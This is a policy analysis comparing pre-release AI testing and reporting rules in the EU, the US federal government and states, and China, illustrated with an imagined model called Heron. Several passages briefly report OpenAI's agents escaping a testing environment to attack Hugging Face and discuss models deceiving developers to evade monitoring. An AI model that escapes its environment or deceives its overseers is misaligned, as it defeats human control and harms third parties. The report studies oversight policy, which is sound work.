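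The Act follows the EU's tradition in product safety. The maker of a toy or an ordinary machine usually checks that it meets the rules before selling it, while public authorities inspect goods on the market and can have dangerous ones removed. Similarly, the Act has developers test their AI models before release, and the office checks afterwards whether they did it properly.

This arrangement lets a company launch in Europe on the same day as elsewhere. A small European developer does not have to pay to keep a finished model idle while officials work through a queue. That queue could be long, because only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe.

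Virkkunen has also defended the Act because it "gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public interest", in a statement quoted in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. Developers can read their duties in advance, their launch dates do not depend on an official's judgement, and the Commission must give reasons when it demands access. But the certainty is incomplete because it is unclear whether Article 92 covers unreleased models.

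Critics object that the office acts too late to prevent the harms that worry governments most. A criminal could use a new model for a cyber attack on the day it launches, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment, with no customer involved. The procedure is also slow. Eleven weeks after the first requests for information, the office was still analysing the answers and had not begun to test a model from either company it was questioning.

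The Act's defenders can reply that developers must already test before release, and that the notice under Article 52 gives the office months to prepare its questions. A company that expects an inspection after release has a reason to test carefully beforehand. Virkkunen has said that the Commission will guide companies on how to evaluate their models and how much time to allow. This could lead developers to test for longer even without a standstill duty. If a danger is urgent, the Commission can try to use its interim measures.

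The usefulness of these replies depends on whether the office can check what developers tell it. In a November letter to EU leaders, campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. The signatories, whose letter Uuk summarises, asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. They accepted the Act's design but wanted the Commission to go beyond requesting information and also evaluate models, remove them from the market and impose fines.

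Martino Lena (2026) also criticises this in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, arguing that developers decide what counts as safe, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose that these are decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. Hungary has gone further, proposing to place EU safety teams inside the laboratories. An official working there who learned of a dangerous ability in June could warn the Commission before an August launch, but the Commission would still need a legal basis for stopping the launch.

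## Notice and disclosure without access: American reporting duties since 2023

American lawmakers have mostly required developers to report on their models rather than hand them over for testing. President Biden began this in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110, which made companies tell the federal government about their largest training runs. President Trump revoked it fifteen months later. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that require companies to publish safety documents and report serious incidents. None of these rules set aside time for officials to test a model.

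### Executive Order 14110

The order covered companies developing, or intending to develop, very capable general-purpose models. Until the Commerce Department chose a different definition, the reporting threshold was 10²⁶ training operations, or 10²³ for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data. A company had to report its current and planned training runs, who held the model weights, how it protected them from theft, and the results of red-team (adversarial) tests.

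The government relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industries that matter to national defence. That part of the act lets the government survey companies but not hold back a product, which helps explain why the order required reports but no waiting period. Opponents argued that a law about defence supplies could not support permanent oversight of commercial software, but no court ruled on the question. In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used the act to compel the first reports.

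The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in September 2024. It would have required companies to report each quarter any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, which the company would have had 30 days to answer.

With these intervals, the bureau could easily have missed the weeks in which Heron, the imagined model, was finished but unreleased. Heron's developer set the computing budget on 4 January, so the first notification would have been due on 15 April. Even if the bureau had sent its questions that day, the answers could have arrived as late as 15 May, two days before employees started using the model and too early for many test results. The next notification would have been due on 15 July, with answers by 14 August, five days after the public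 launch. The bureau could still have learned a good deal about the industry from the notifications and answers.

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office, before the bureau had completed the rule. Three days later he issued an order prioritizing deregulation (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026).

### What the three state laws require

California acted first, with Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's Senate Bill 315 follow it closely. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine argues in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three laws amount to a national standard in practice, because developers offer their models everywhere. Congress could still displace them. Mondaq's *Congress And State Lawmakers Are Racing To Keep Up With AI* (2026) describes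 a draft bill that would override certain state laws for three years.

All three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. The heavier duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines that risk as a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For each new model, the companies must also publish a transparency report summarising their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved.

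| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 |
| Company's own filing | None | Statement of ownership and contacts, every two years | The same, every year |
| Report on a new model | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Risks from internal use | Summary of any assessment every three months, or on another schedule the company sets | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule | Same, but the state must agree to another schedule |
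| Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | 72 hours after it has reason to believe that one occurred |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
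| Officials' access to the model | No provision | None under the reporting duties; the state can also make rules | No provision; private auditors see company materials |

Heron's report would be due by 28 June, when the sixty partners receive the model and it counts as deployed. The public would then have the report six weeks before the general launch on 9 August. But all three laws exclude supply that is primarily for developing or evaluating a model, so the report could wait until the launch if the developer could show that its partners were mainly evaluating Heron. Giving the model to a government tester such as CAISI wouldn't count as deployment either, so the laws don't hinder voluntary tests.

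A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current statement on file, a requirement that resembles licensing. The statement described in New York State Senate's *S. 8828* identifies the company, its addresses, its main owners and three contacts, but need not mention any model. New York's new office, inside the Department of Financial Services, can prescribe the form and require further information in it. The act also has a section on rulemaking, so the office may eventually ask for more.

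The summaries on internal use come closest to an early warning. If Heron's developer reported at the end of each calendar quarter, a summary sent on 30 June could describe risks that had existed inside the company since 17 May. California's duty covers "any assessment" of those risks, and the law leaves the method to the company's framework. The state's emergency services office receives the summary in confidence but has no power under the act to examine the model.

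Illinois is the only one of the three states to require independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, an outside firm with no financial interest in the developer must check each year whether the developer has complied. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor gets all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted safety documents, though the developer may make auditors read them on its premises and forbid them to take copies. An auditor might discover that a developer skipped a test it had promised to run. But the audit covers a year of compliance and internal controls, so it could come months after a launch, and the auditor need not test the model.

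### The duties that lawmakers dropped

California's legislature had passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing the model or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill would have barred both release and practical internal use if the risk was unreasonable.

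Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to objections from the technology industry. Critics had complained about new liability for developers, the shutdown requirement, and a duty on cloud companies to identify their customers, according to the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2025).

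Legislators then removed further duties from SB 53. One draft required yearly outside audits from 2030, to give an auditing industry time to develop, according to a California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law doesn't require audits. Lawmakers also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential, according to a later California Legislature analysis. For the smallest company that counts as a large developer, $1 million is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, while the AI Office can fine a company up to 3 percent.

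The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, would have prohibited a large developer from deploying a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that lawmakers amend it, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendment, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the whole article and removed the prohibition on deployment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that much of the new text came from California.

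Neither SB 1047 nor the original RAISE Act would have let a regulator test a model before its launch. The developer would have judged the risk itself, and if it wanted to release the model, it would have been inclined to find the risk reasonable. The bills' bans on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk could still have mattered if evidence reached the state. If an employee had warned the attorney general in July that Heron could help someone make a biological weapon, the release would have been unlawful, and the state would have had a strong reason to go to court before 9 August.

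Under the enacted laws, the attorney general would have to look for a breach of the company's own framework. If the framework promised not to release a model with that ability, releasing Heron would break the law and carry a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation. But the company decides what the framework promises and may change it, and it has 30 days to publish a change and the reasons for it. A developer that removed the promise on 8 August could launch the next day and publish the new version on 7 September. It would have to avoid misleading statements in the meantime, and the transparency report might well reveal the change.

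### What a usable notice would contain

A notice helps testers only if it arrives when there is a model to test and enough time to test it. If CAISI wanted two weeks to set up its software and then 20 business days with Heron before the partners received it on 28 June, the notice would have to arrive in mid-May, about when employees begin to use the model. The EU's notice comes in January, and the American state laws don't require the developer to publish anything about a particular model until 28 June.

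The notice would need to give the expected dates of internal use, partner access and general launch. Developers move launch dates, sometimes because a rival has released something, so they would also have to report any change promptly. The transparency reports in all three states must include a release date, but a company can publish that date on the day of release.

Testers also need to know which version they will receive and how it differs from the one planned for the public. In the joint tests of o1, faults in an early version took up part of the access period. A precise notice would identify the checkpoint, list any safeguards still missing and perhaps include a cryptographic hash, none of which the state laws require. The hash is a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Testers could later ask the developer to compute the hash of the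 released model and check whether the two match, but if the model runs on the company's own servers, they would have to trust the company or inspect the servers.

The notice would also describe the method of access, including whether testers work over a remote connection or on the company's premises, whether they get a helpful-only version, how many queries they can run, and whether the company records their questions. It would name an engineer who can fix a broken connection. New York and Illinois will at least have a contact at each large company, but that person's duty is to receive inquiries. California requires only that the transparency report include a way for the public to get in touch.

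Testers can make better use of a short testing window if they already know about a model's hazards. If the developer's staff had found in April that Heron was unusually good at finding software flaws, CAISI could bring in cyber specialists and skip easier tasks. Executive Order 14110 came closest to providing this information, because it required developers to report red-team results. The states' internal-use summaries may contain similar warnings, but they need not cover what outside customers could do with a model. They also go to emergency or financial officials, who would have to find specialists to read them.

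The developer would have to keep giving notice after the first filing, because it may retrain Heron during the tests or connect it to new tools on 4 October, as planned. State law requires a new report for a "substantially modified" version, but the developer defines in its own framework which changes are substantial, and it can again wait until release to publish the report. New tools might not count as a modification if the model's weights stay the same.

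Developers could object that advance notice exposes commercial plans and that a leaked launch date would help competitors. The state laws already deal with a similar problem by exempting internal-use summaries and incident reports from public records requests. Preparing such a notice would take little work, because a company that is about to test and launch a model already has most of the information. The objection that is harder to answer is that testers would still depend on voluntary agreements like CAISI's, or on a separate access duty, to get the model itself.

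New York's office may pass internal-use summaries to other government bodies, whereas California's and Illinois's sharing provisions name incident reports but not those summaries. A New York official who read something alarming about Heron on 30 June could send it to CAISI, which could ask the developer for the model under their agreement. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

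### Carrying out the laws

Supporters defend disclosure as a way to learn before writing stricter rules. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie study by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, argues that officials may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, but that people may be harmed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence that would let officials choose better.

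Singer and colleagues describe the law as trusting companies to manage risks while letting public bodies verify their claims. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation disagrees in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), arguing that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The enacted text supports the critics on this point, because it protects employees who report dangers and punishes false statements but gives officials no power to inspect a model or repeat a company's test. A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill set no particular standards for what companies disclose, so their reports may be hard to compare.

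By late 2026 California was still making basic decisions about how to apply the law. According to Singer and colleagues, these included which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. They conclude that the state must strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also disclose that several contributors had by then moved to organizations with a stake in these decisions, including one to the emergency services office and one to Anthropic. California's first public summary of incidents is due in 2027, New York's in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029, so outsiders have little official evidence for now.

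The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed a possible gap in incident reporting. A developer might have no duty to report an escape that does little damage, even though a regulator may need to know about it before the next release. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the statute defines that risk in terms of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The attack would most plausibly be reportable under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring and thereby shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But OpenAI could have argued that its agents had escaped without deceiving anyone in that sense.

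California has since begun to expand its supply of outside testers. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that create a register of AI auditors and a system for accrediting independent verifiers. The laws don't require developers to commission audits, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, but a company that does may reduce its legal liability. On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to put the laws into effect about a year early and asked a group of experts how to strengthen the rules.

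Their recommendations, published on 18 November, would go well beyond disclosure. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that companies would have to undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment, and that the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* notes that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to pursue the plan. The legislature, which was due to return on 7 December, must still approve it.

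## China: assessment and filing before a public service opens

In China, officials test a generative AI service before it opens to the public, and the company cannot launch it until they are satisfied. Neither the EU nor any American state requires this. The requirement is based on the central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August of that year. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the procedure and looks mainly for politically unacceptable or otherwise illegal content.

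### Which services need clearance

The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. That includes companies that offer a model through an API, which lets other firms' software use it. Companies and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public are exempt. An internal deployment like Heron's in May would therefore not need clearance, however capable the model was.

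Article 17 requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to complete a security assessment and a filing. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise, a pseudonymous analyst who interviewed Chinese lawyers about the procedure between April and June 2024, reports that in practice this covers all typical chatbots and image generators. The measures set no computing-power threshold, and ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* points out that a student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba.

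A company that builds, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs the full filing. A company whose app calls a model that the CAC has already cleared only has to register the app, according to *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026), a guide for foreign companies. Local cyberspace offices handle these registrations.

### How a filing became an approval

The filing looks like a notification duty in the written rules, because Article 17 refers companies to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms that let them file up to ten working days after a service opens. The CAC then added a second, much more demanding procedure for public chatbots and similar products, with few formal rules. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

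A company normally completes the older algorithm registration first, which is largely a formality. For the second procedure, it submits a report on its own safety assessment, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It also gives the provincial cyberspace office accounts for testing the unreleased service. Some lawyers said the regulator had contracted these tests out. If the testers object to the answers, the company fine-tunes the model and submits it again, sometimes several times. Once the CAC accepts the filing, it adds the service to a public list. The lawyers' accounts conflicted on some points, such as whether the company or the regulator starts the second procedure. Practice could also change within three months.

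Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who say that many companies merely register their assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan argues that officials made registration work like a licence by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan, since officials could try a service before its launch and keep it offline.

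The CAC therefore has the power to approve services, and a service is not approved automatically if the review takes too long. Article 17 sets no time limit for the review, so officials can hold up a service without ever refusing it. If a service does badly in the assessment, the company adjusts the model and tries again. The CAC publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many companies gave up.

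In *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, Carvao (2026) warns American policymakers that a safety review can gradually become a licensing regime, and asks Congress to define the risks the review covers and set timelines. China's experience supports the warning, because the filing requirement became an approval requirement without any change to Article 17.

After a service launches, providers must still explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors, and the authorities can order corrections or suspend the service. The CAC can also have other agencies block a foreign service that breaks the rules.

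### What the tests measure

No official account describes what the CAC's own testers ask. The best guide is the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that supports the filing procedure and took effect on 1 November 2025. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek helped draft it.

The standard lists 31 kinds of risk. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or harming the national image, and nine concern discrimination. The rest include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy, and inaccurate answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. The company must run three tests on the model's answers.

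| Test | Minimum size of question bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of answers | 2,000 | At least 1,000 for human graders and 1,000 for software | At least 90 percent of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | At least 300 | At least 95 percent refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | At least 300 | At most 5 percent refused |

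The third test stops a company from passing by making its model refuse every sensitive question. Its questions cover China's political system, history and national heroes, among other subjects. Companies must update all three question banks at least monthly. They also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it weekly. Real filings may involve far more questions. ChinaTalk cites a Wall Street Journal report of databases holding 20,000 to 70,000.

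Content controls begin before training. A company may not use a data source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Chinese analysts call this approach "safe in, safe out", according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*.

The list of 31 risks does not include a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks or to help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It does include promoting terrorism and endangering national security, so a company could ask its model about explosives. But the company would be judging whether the answer was acceptable, and a refusal would not show what information the model could otherwise provide. The security clauses cover other problems, such as backdoors hidden in a model and attacks on the service itself.

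*Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes these standards to Chinese leaders' concern about output the Communist Party finds objectionable. It also questions how closely companies will follow them in the rush to develop new models.

Dangerous capabilities have received more attention outside the filing procedure than within it. The developer Zhipu AI has said that NetEase, another company, assesses its models for them before deployment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference, recommends such tests where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, and recommends that developers set capability thresholds in advance. Staff from Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the report, but its recommendations are not binding.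 In early 2026 ChinaTalk found that the CAC rarely emphasised weapons or loss of control, and that weak results from leading Chinese companies on tests of these risks had drawn little official response.

### How many services have cleared, and how fast

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 services had completed filing and 955 applications had registered, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Of these, 133 services and 224 applications were new since the end of August. Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* gives 302 filed services at the end of 2024, and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 a year later. These totals do not equal the number of models or companies, according to ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA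 generativa registrados en el país* (2026).

Accounts of the waiting time differ. A ChinaTalk reporter posed as a student founder in early 2026 and asked compliance firms for quotes. The reporter reported that a review typically took two to five months and that a failed application could stretch the process to a year. The firms charged roughly $2,000 to $11,000, so they had an interest in making the process look hard. Beijing officials, who had an interest in making it look easy, announced on 28 February that the city's average had fallen from four months to two. They credited one-to-one guidance for companies, according to *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a report from the small newswire gmt8press.

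If Heron's developer were Chinese and filed on 17 May, when the model was ready for staff, a review of two to five months would end between 17 July and 17 October. The company would either launch on 9 August as planned or be up to ten weeks late.

The figures also suggest that officials must divide their attention among many services. If 133 services clear every two months and each review takes two months, about 133 are under review at any one time. If each review takes five months, more than 330 are. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the volume and considering a lighter procedure for all but high-risk models.

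Updates seem to receive less scrutiny. Under the standard, companies repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, and Article 17 provides for changes to a filing. But the CAC recorded only one such change in September and October, so most updates probably reached users without another official test.

### Publishing a model without opening a service

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that ranked first on a leaderboard for one kind of coding. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, wrote that he was surprised Beijing still allowed such a capable model to be released with open weights, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*.

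The Interim Measures do not appear to have required Moonshot to get any clearance before publishing the weights. They regulate services that provide generated content to the public in mainland China. A company that posts weights for download supplies a file, and whoever runs the model for the public provides the service. This is an interpretation, since the Measures do not mention weights. Just Security describes a Chinese court ruling on infringement that made a similar distinction between supplying an open model and modifying it for commercial use.

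A company in Germany could therefore have built a public chatbot on K3 without asking the CAC, while a Chinese company that fine-tuned K3 for the same purpose would have had to file and wait. A Chinese developer can also offer its own chatbot abroad before the domestic version has cleared, and Bit Wise suggested some might do so. The check controls what the Chinese public reads but does not stop an attacker from downloading a dangerous model's weights.

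Beijing could close this gap. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* argues that the government can stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, by legal or other means. It concludes that officials did not see K3, or the earlier DeepSeek V4 and GLM 5.2, as an unacceptable risk. This assumes that officials knew what the models could do, which they would not have learned from the content tests.

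The state also gains from open release. The Jamestown Foundation explains that government, financial and military users can run open models offline on classified data, and that no foreign supplier can cut them off. In July 2026 an industry ministry official said that downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed 10 billion worldwide, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

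### Why the waiting time is a poor guide to capability testing

China's record weakens the objection that a binding check before launch would halt releases. Companies got 497 services through the check in the first ten months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. Yicai Global's *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* describes a run of Chinese models that summer, but this is weaker evidence because companies could publish the weights without waiting for the check. The check may also have delayed some services by months, and there is no similar Chinese market without it for comparison.

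The two-to-five-month wait is a poor guide to how long officials would need to test for dangerous capabilities. Content tests use questions written in advance, and software can grade many of the answers. A model can answer a thousand questions quickly, so paperwork, queues and retraining probably account for much of the wait. Capability testers have to draw out a model's full ability, usually by using a helpful-only version, and an ordinary test account on a finished service would not give them access to one.

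The pass mark would not transfer either. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The test measures the overall rate well, with a standard error of just under one percentage point at the pass mark. But a company's bank of 2,000 questions may include only 50 on a given risk, or 20 for some risks. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those 50, and a model that failed every one could still score above 90 percent. Such failures may be tolerable for insults or copied text, but a single accurate set of instructions for a biological weapon could cause enormous harm.

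The CAC already has procedures that a new testing body would have to build. Companies give officials accounts before launch, hold back the service during the review and retrain the model when testers object. The regulator could add capability tests if it had the specialists and the power to demand versions of the model without refusal training. It would also have to extend the review requirement to published weights, or developers could release a model like K3 before the testers had seen it.

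## The US executive order of June 2026: from 90 days to 30

Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, developers can choose to give the US government up to 30 days to test a powerful model before they share it with selected partners. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days. The order followed two months of argument in Washington about a model that Anthropic had decided not to offer to the public.

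### Mythos Preview and the defenders' head start

Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at finding flaws in software, so in April Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

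The limited release gave defenders a head start. A partner could run the model on its own code, check which reported flaws were real, write repairs and send them to customers, who then had to install them. An attacker with the same model could find the same flaws and would need only one that somebody had not yet repaired. The partners therefore gained from every week in which they had the model and attackers did not, as long as they could keep up with the flaws it found.

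A bipartisan group of 32 House members wrote to the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, urging him to act on models that find flaws faster than companies and governments can patch them, Axios' *AI+ Government* reported. The thousands of flaws the model found show how capable it was, but they are a poor measure of protection, because a flaw remains dangerous until users have installed the patch.

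### The bargaining over length

By the spring, officials were considering some form of vetting, and they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a possible order. Tom's Hardware reports that an early, unsigned draft would have made the review mandatory. In May the administration was considering a process that could have given the government an approval power, requiring companies to get a "green light" before releasing an advanced model, according to a Politico report cited by the Miami Herald.

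The companies had reasons to cooperate with a milder arrangement. Sources at leading developers said they wanted to get defensive tools to network defenders faster, and Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) adds that the companies saw a partnership as a way to avoid harsher measures.

IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* cites a Politico report in which anonymous sources described three camps within the White House. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, favoured innovation over regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions because foreign adversaries might turn models such as Mythos into weapons. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look at their models. The signed order largely follows Wiles and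 Bessent's approach.

The White House had planned a signing ceremony for 21 May but abruptly cancelled it. Sacks had reportedly warned the president that a voluntary review could become mandatory in practice. Trump signed the order twelve days later, with the review period cut from 90 days to 30. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the change the industry's latest victory in its effort to avoid heavier federal oversight.

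These accounts attribute the cut to the companies' wish for lighter oversight. They mention no estimate of how long tests take, and the order gives no reason for choosing 30 days. So neither figure appears to be based on evidence about testing, though some was available. One of GPT-4's testers had found dangerous capabilities only after two months, which is within a 90-day window but too late for a 30-day one.

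The length matters a good deal for Heron, the imagined model. Its partners receive it on 28 June. Ninety days earlier, on 30 March, pre-training still has almost four weeks to run. Either officials would have had to test an unfinished checkpoint, or the partners would have had to wait until 15 August, 90 days after Heron was ready for staff. If the 90 days only had to end before the public launch, the same wait would have delayed that launch by six days.

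A 30-day window opens on 29 May, twelve days after staff start using Heron, and ends when partners get access. It contains 20 weekdays, but two are federal holidays in 2027, so even the full American window would be slightly shorter than the 20 business days in the EU's code of practice.

### What section 3 provides

Section 3 gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop a classified process for testing a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes this determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Read literally, this means the director sets the threshold, but commentators generally take it to include deciding whether each model is covered.

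The tests in section 3 concern only cyber abilities. They would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking. The order also sets no computing threshold, so a developer cannot tell from its own training plans whether officials will want to see a model.

The order does not mention CAISI, which already had voluntary testing agreements with five developers. CAISI's parent department, Commerce, is only one of the bodies to be consulted. A Commerce spokesperson declined to answer questions about this, according to another issue of Axios' *AI+ Government*.

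The agencies also had to work with developers to design a voluntary framework that lets a company ask whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners". Much of the press described the timing differently. Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), for example, reported that the government would test models up to 30 days before their public release. For Heron, that reading would start the window after the partners had already received the model.

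The order leaves several questions about timing open. "Up to" sets a maximum, so a developer could offer five days and still comply. Officials may need access to a model to decide whether it is covered, and the order does not specify whether that time counts towards the 30 days. It also does not address a developer that skips the partner phase and releases straight to the public. The natural reading is that the period would then end with the public launch, since any partner would first get the model then.

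Officials can also help choose the partners. Section 3 describes early access as a way to strengthen critical infrastructure security, and section 2 directs CISA to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered models where appropriate. The order also sets up a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. These provisions would extend the head start to organisations that a developer might not choose itself.

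But officials test the model before the partners get it, which can delay the partners' repairs by up to 30 days. The delay does little harm if nobody else has a comparable model, but if a rival is about to release one, the partners could lose much of their head start. A developer can avoid the delay by giving officials the model earlier, though they may then test a version that later changes.

Under its last clause, section 3 does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models, so officials cannot cite it to block a launch. The clause applies only to that section, however, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, such as the export controls the government used that summer to have Anthropic suspend another model, Claude Fable 5. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a developer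 could not use it to challenge an unfavourable designation.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies three ways the voluntary design could leave gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the risks. The service also warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about models could become a target for attackers. The order relies on existing budgets and does not settle which bodies should do the technical work.

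### The framework that the White House did not publish

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August. Three days later, White House staff went through it with selected companies. The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would know the framework's details. Everyone else has had to rely on leaks, which may be incomplete.

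According to sources quoted in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either term. Developers were reportedly told to submit a version as close to launch as possible, rather than an early checkpoint. A late version suits safeguard tests better than capability tests, and it is not publicly known whether developers must also supply a version without safeguards. Heron's developer might have little choice about what to submit, since on 29 May the public launch would still be ten weeks away.

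Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and that several officials, rather than a single agency, would take part in the review. Employees would have only limited access to the model during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. If so, the framework would also restrict internal deployment, which most release rules don't cover. Heron's developer would have to limit access to a model that its employees had been using since 17 May, and it might lose up to a month of internal work. A company that relies on its newest model to write code would have a strong reason to offer fewer than 30 days.

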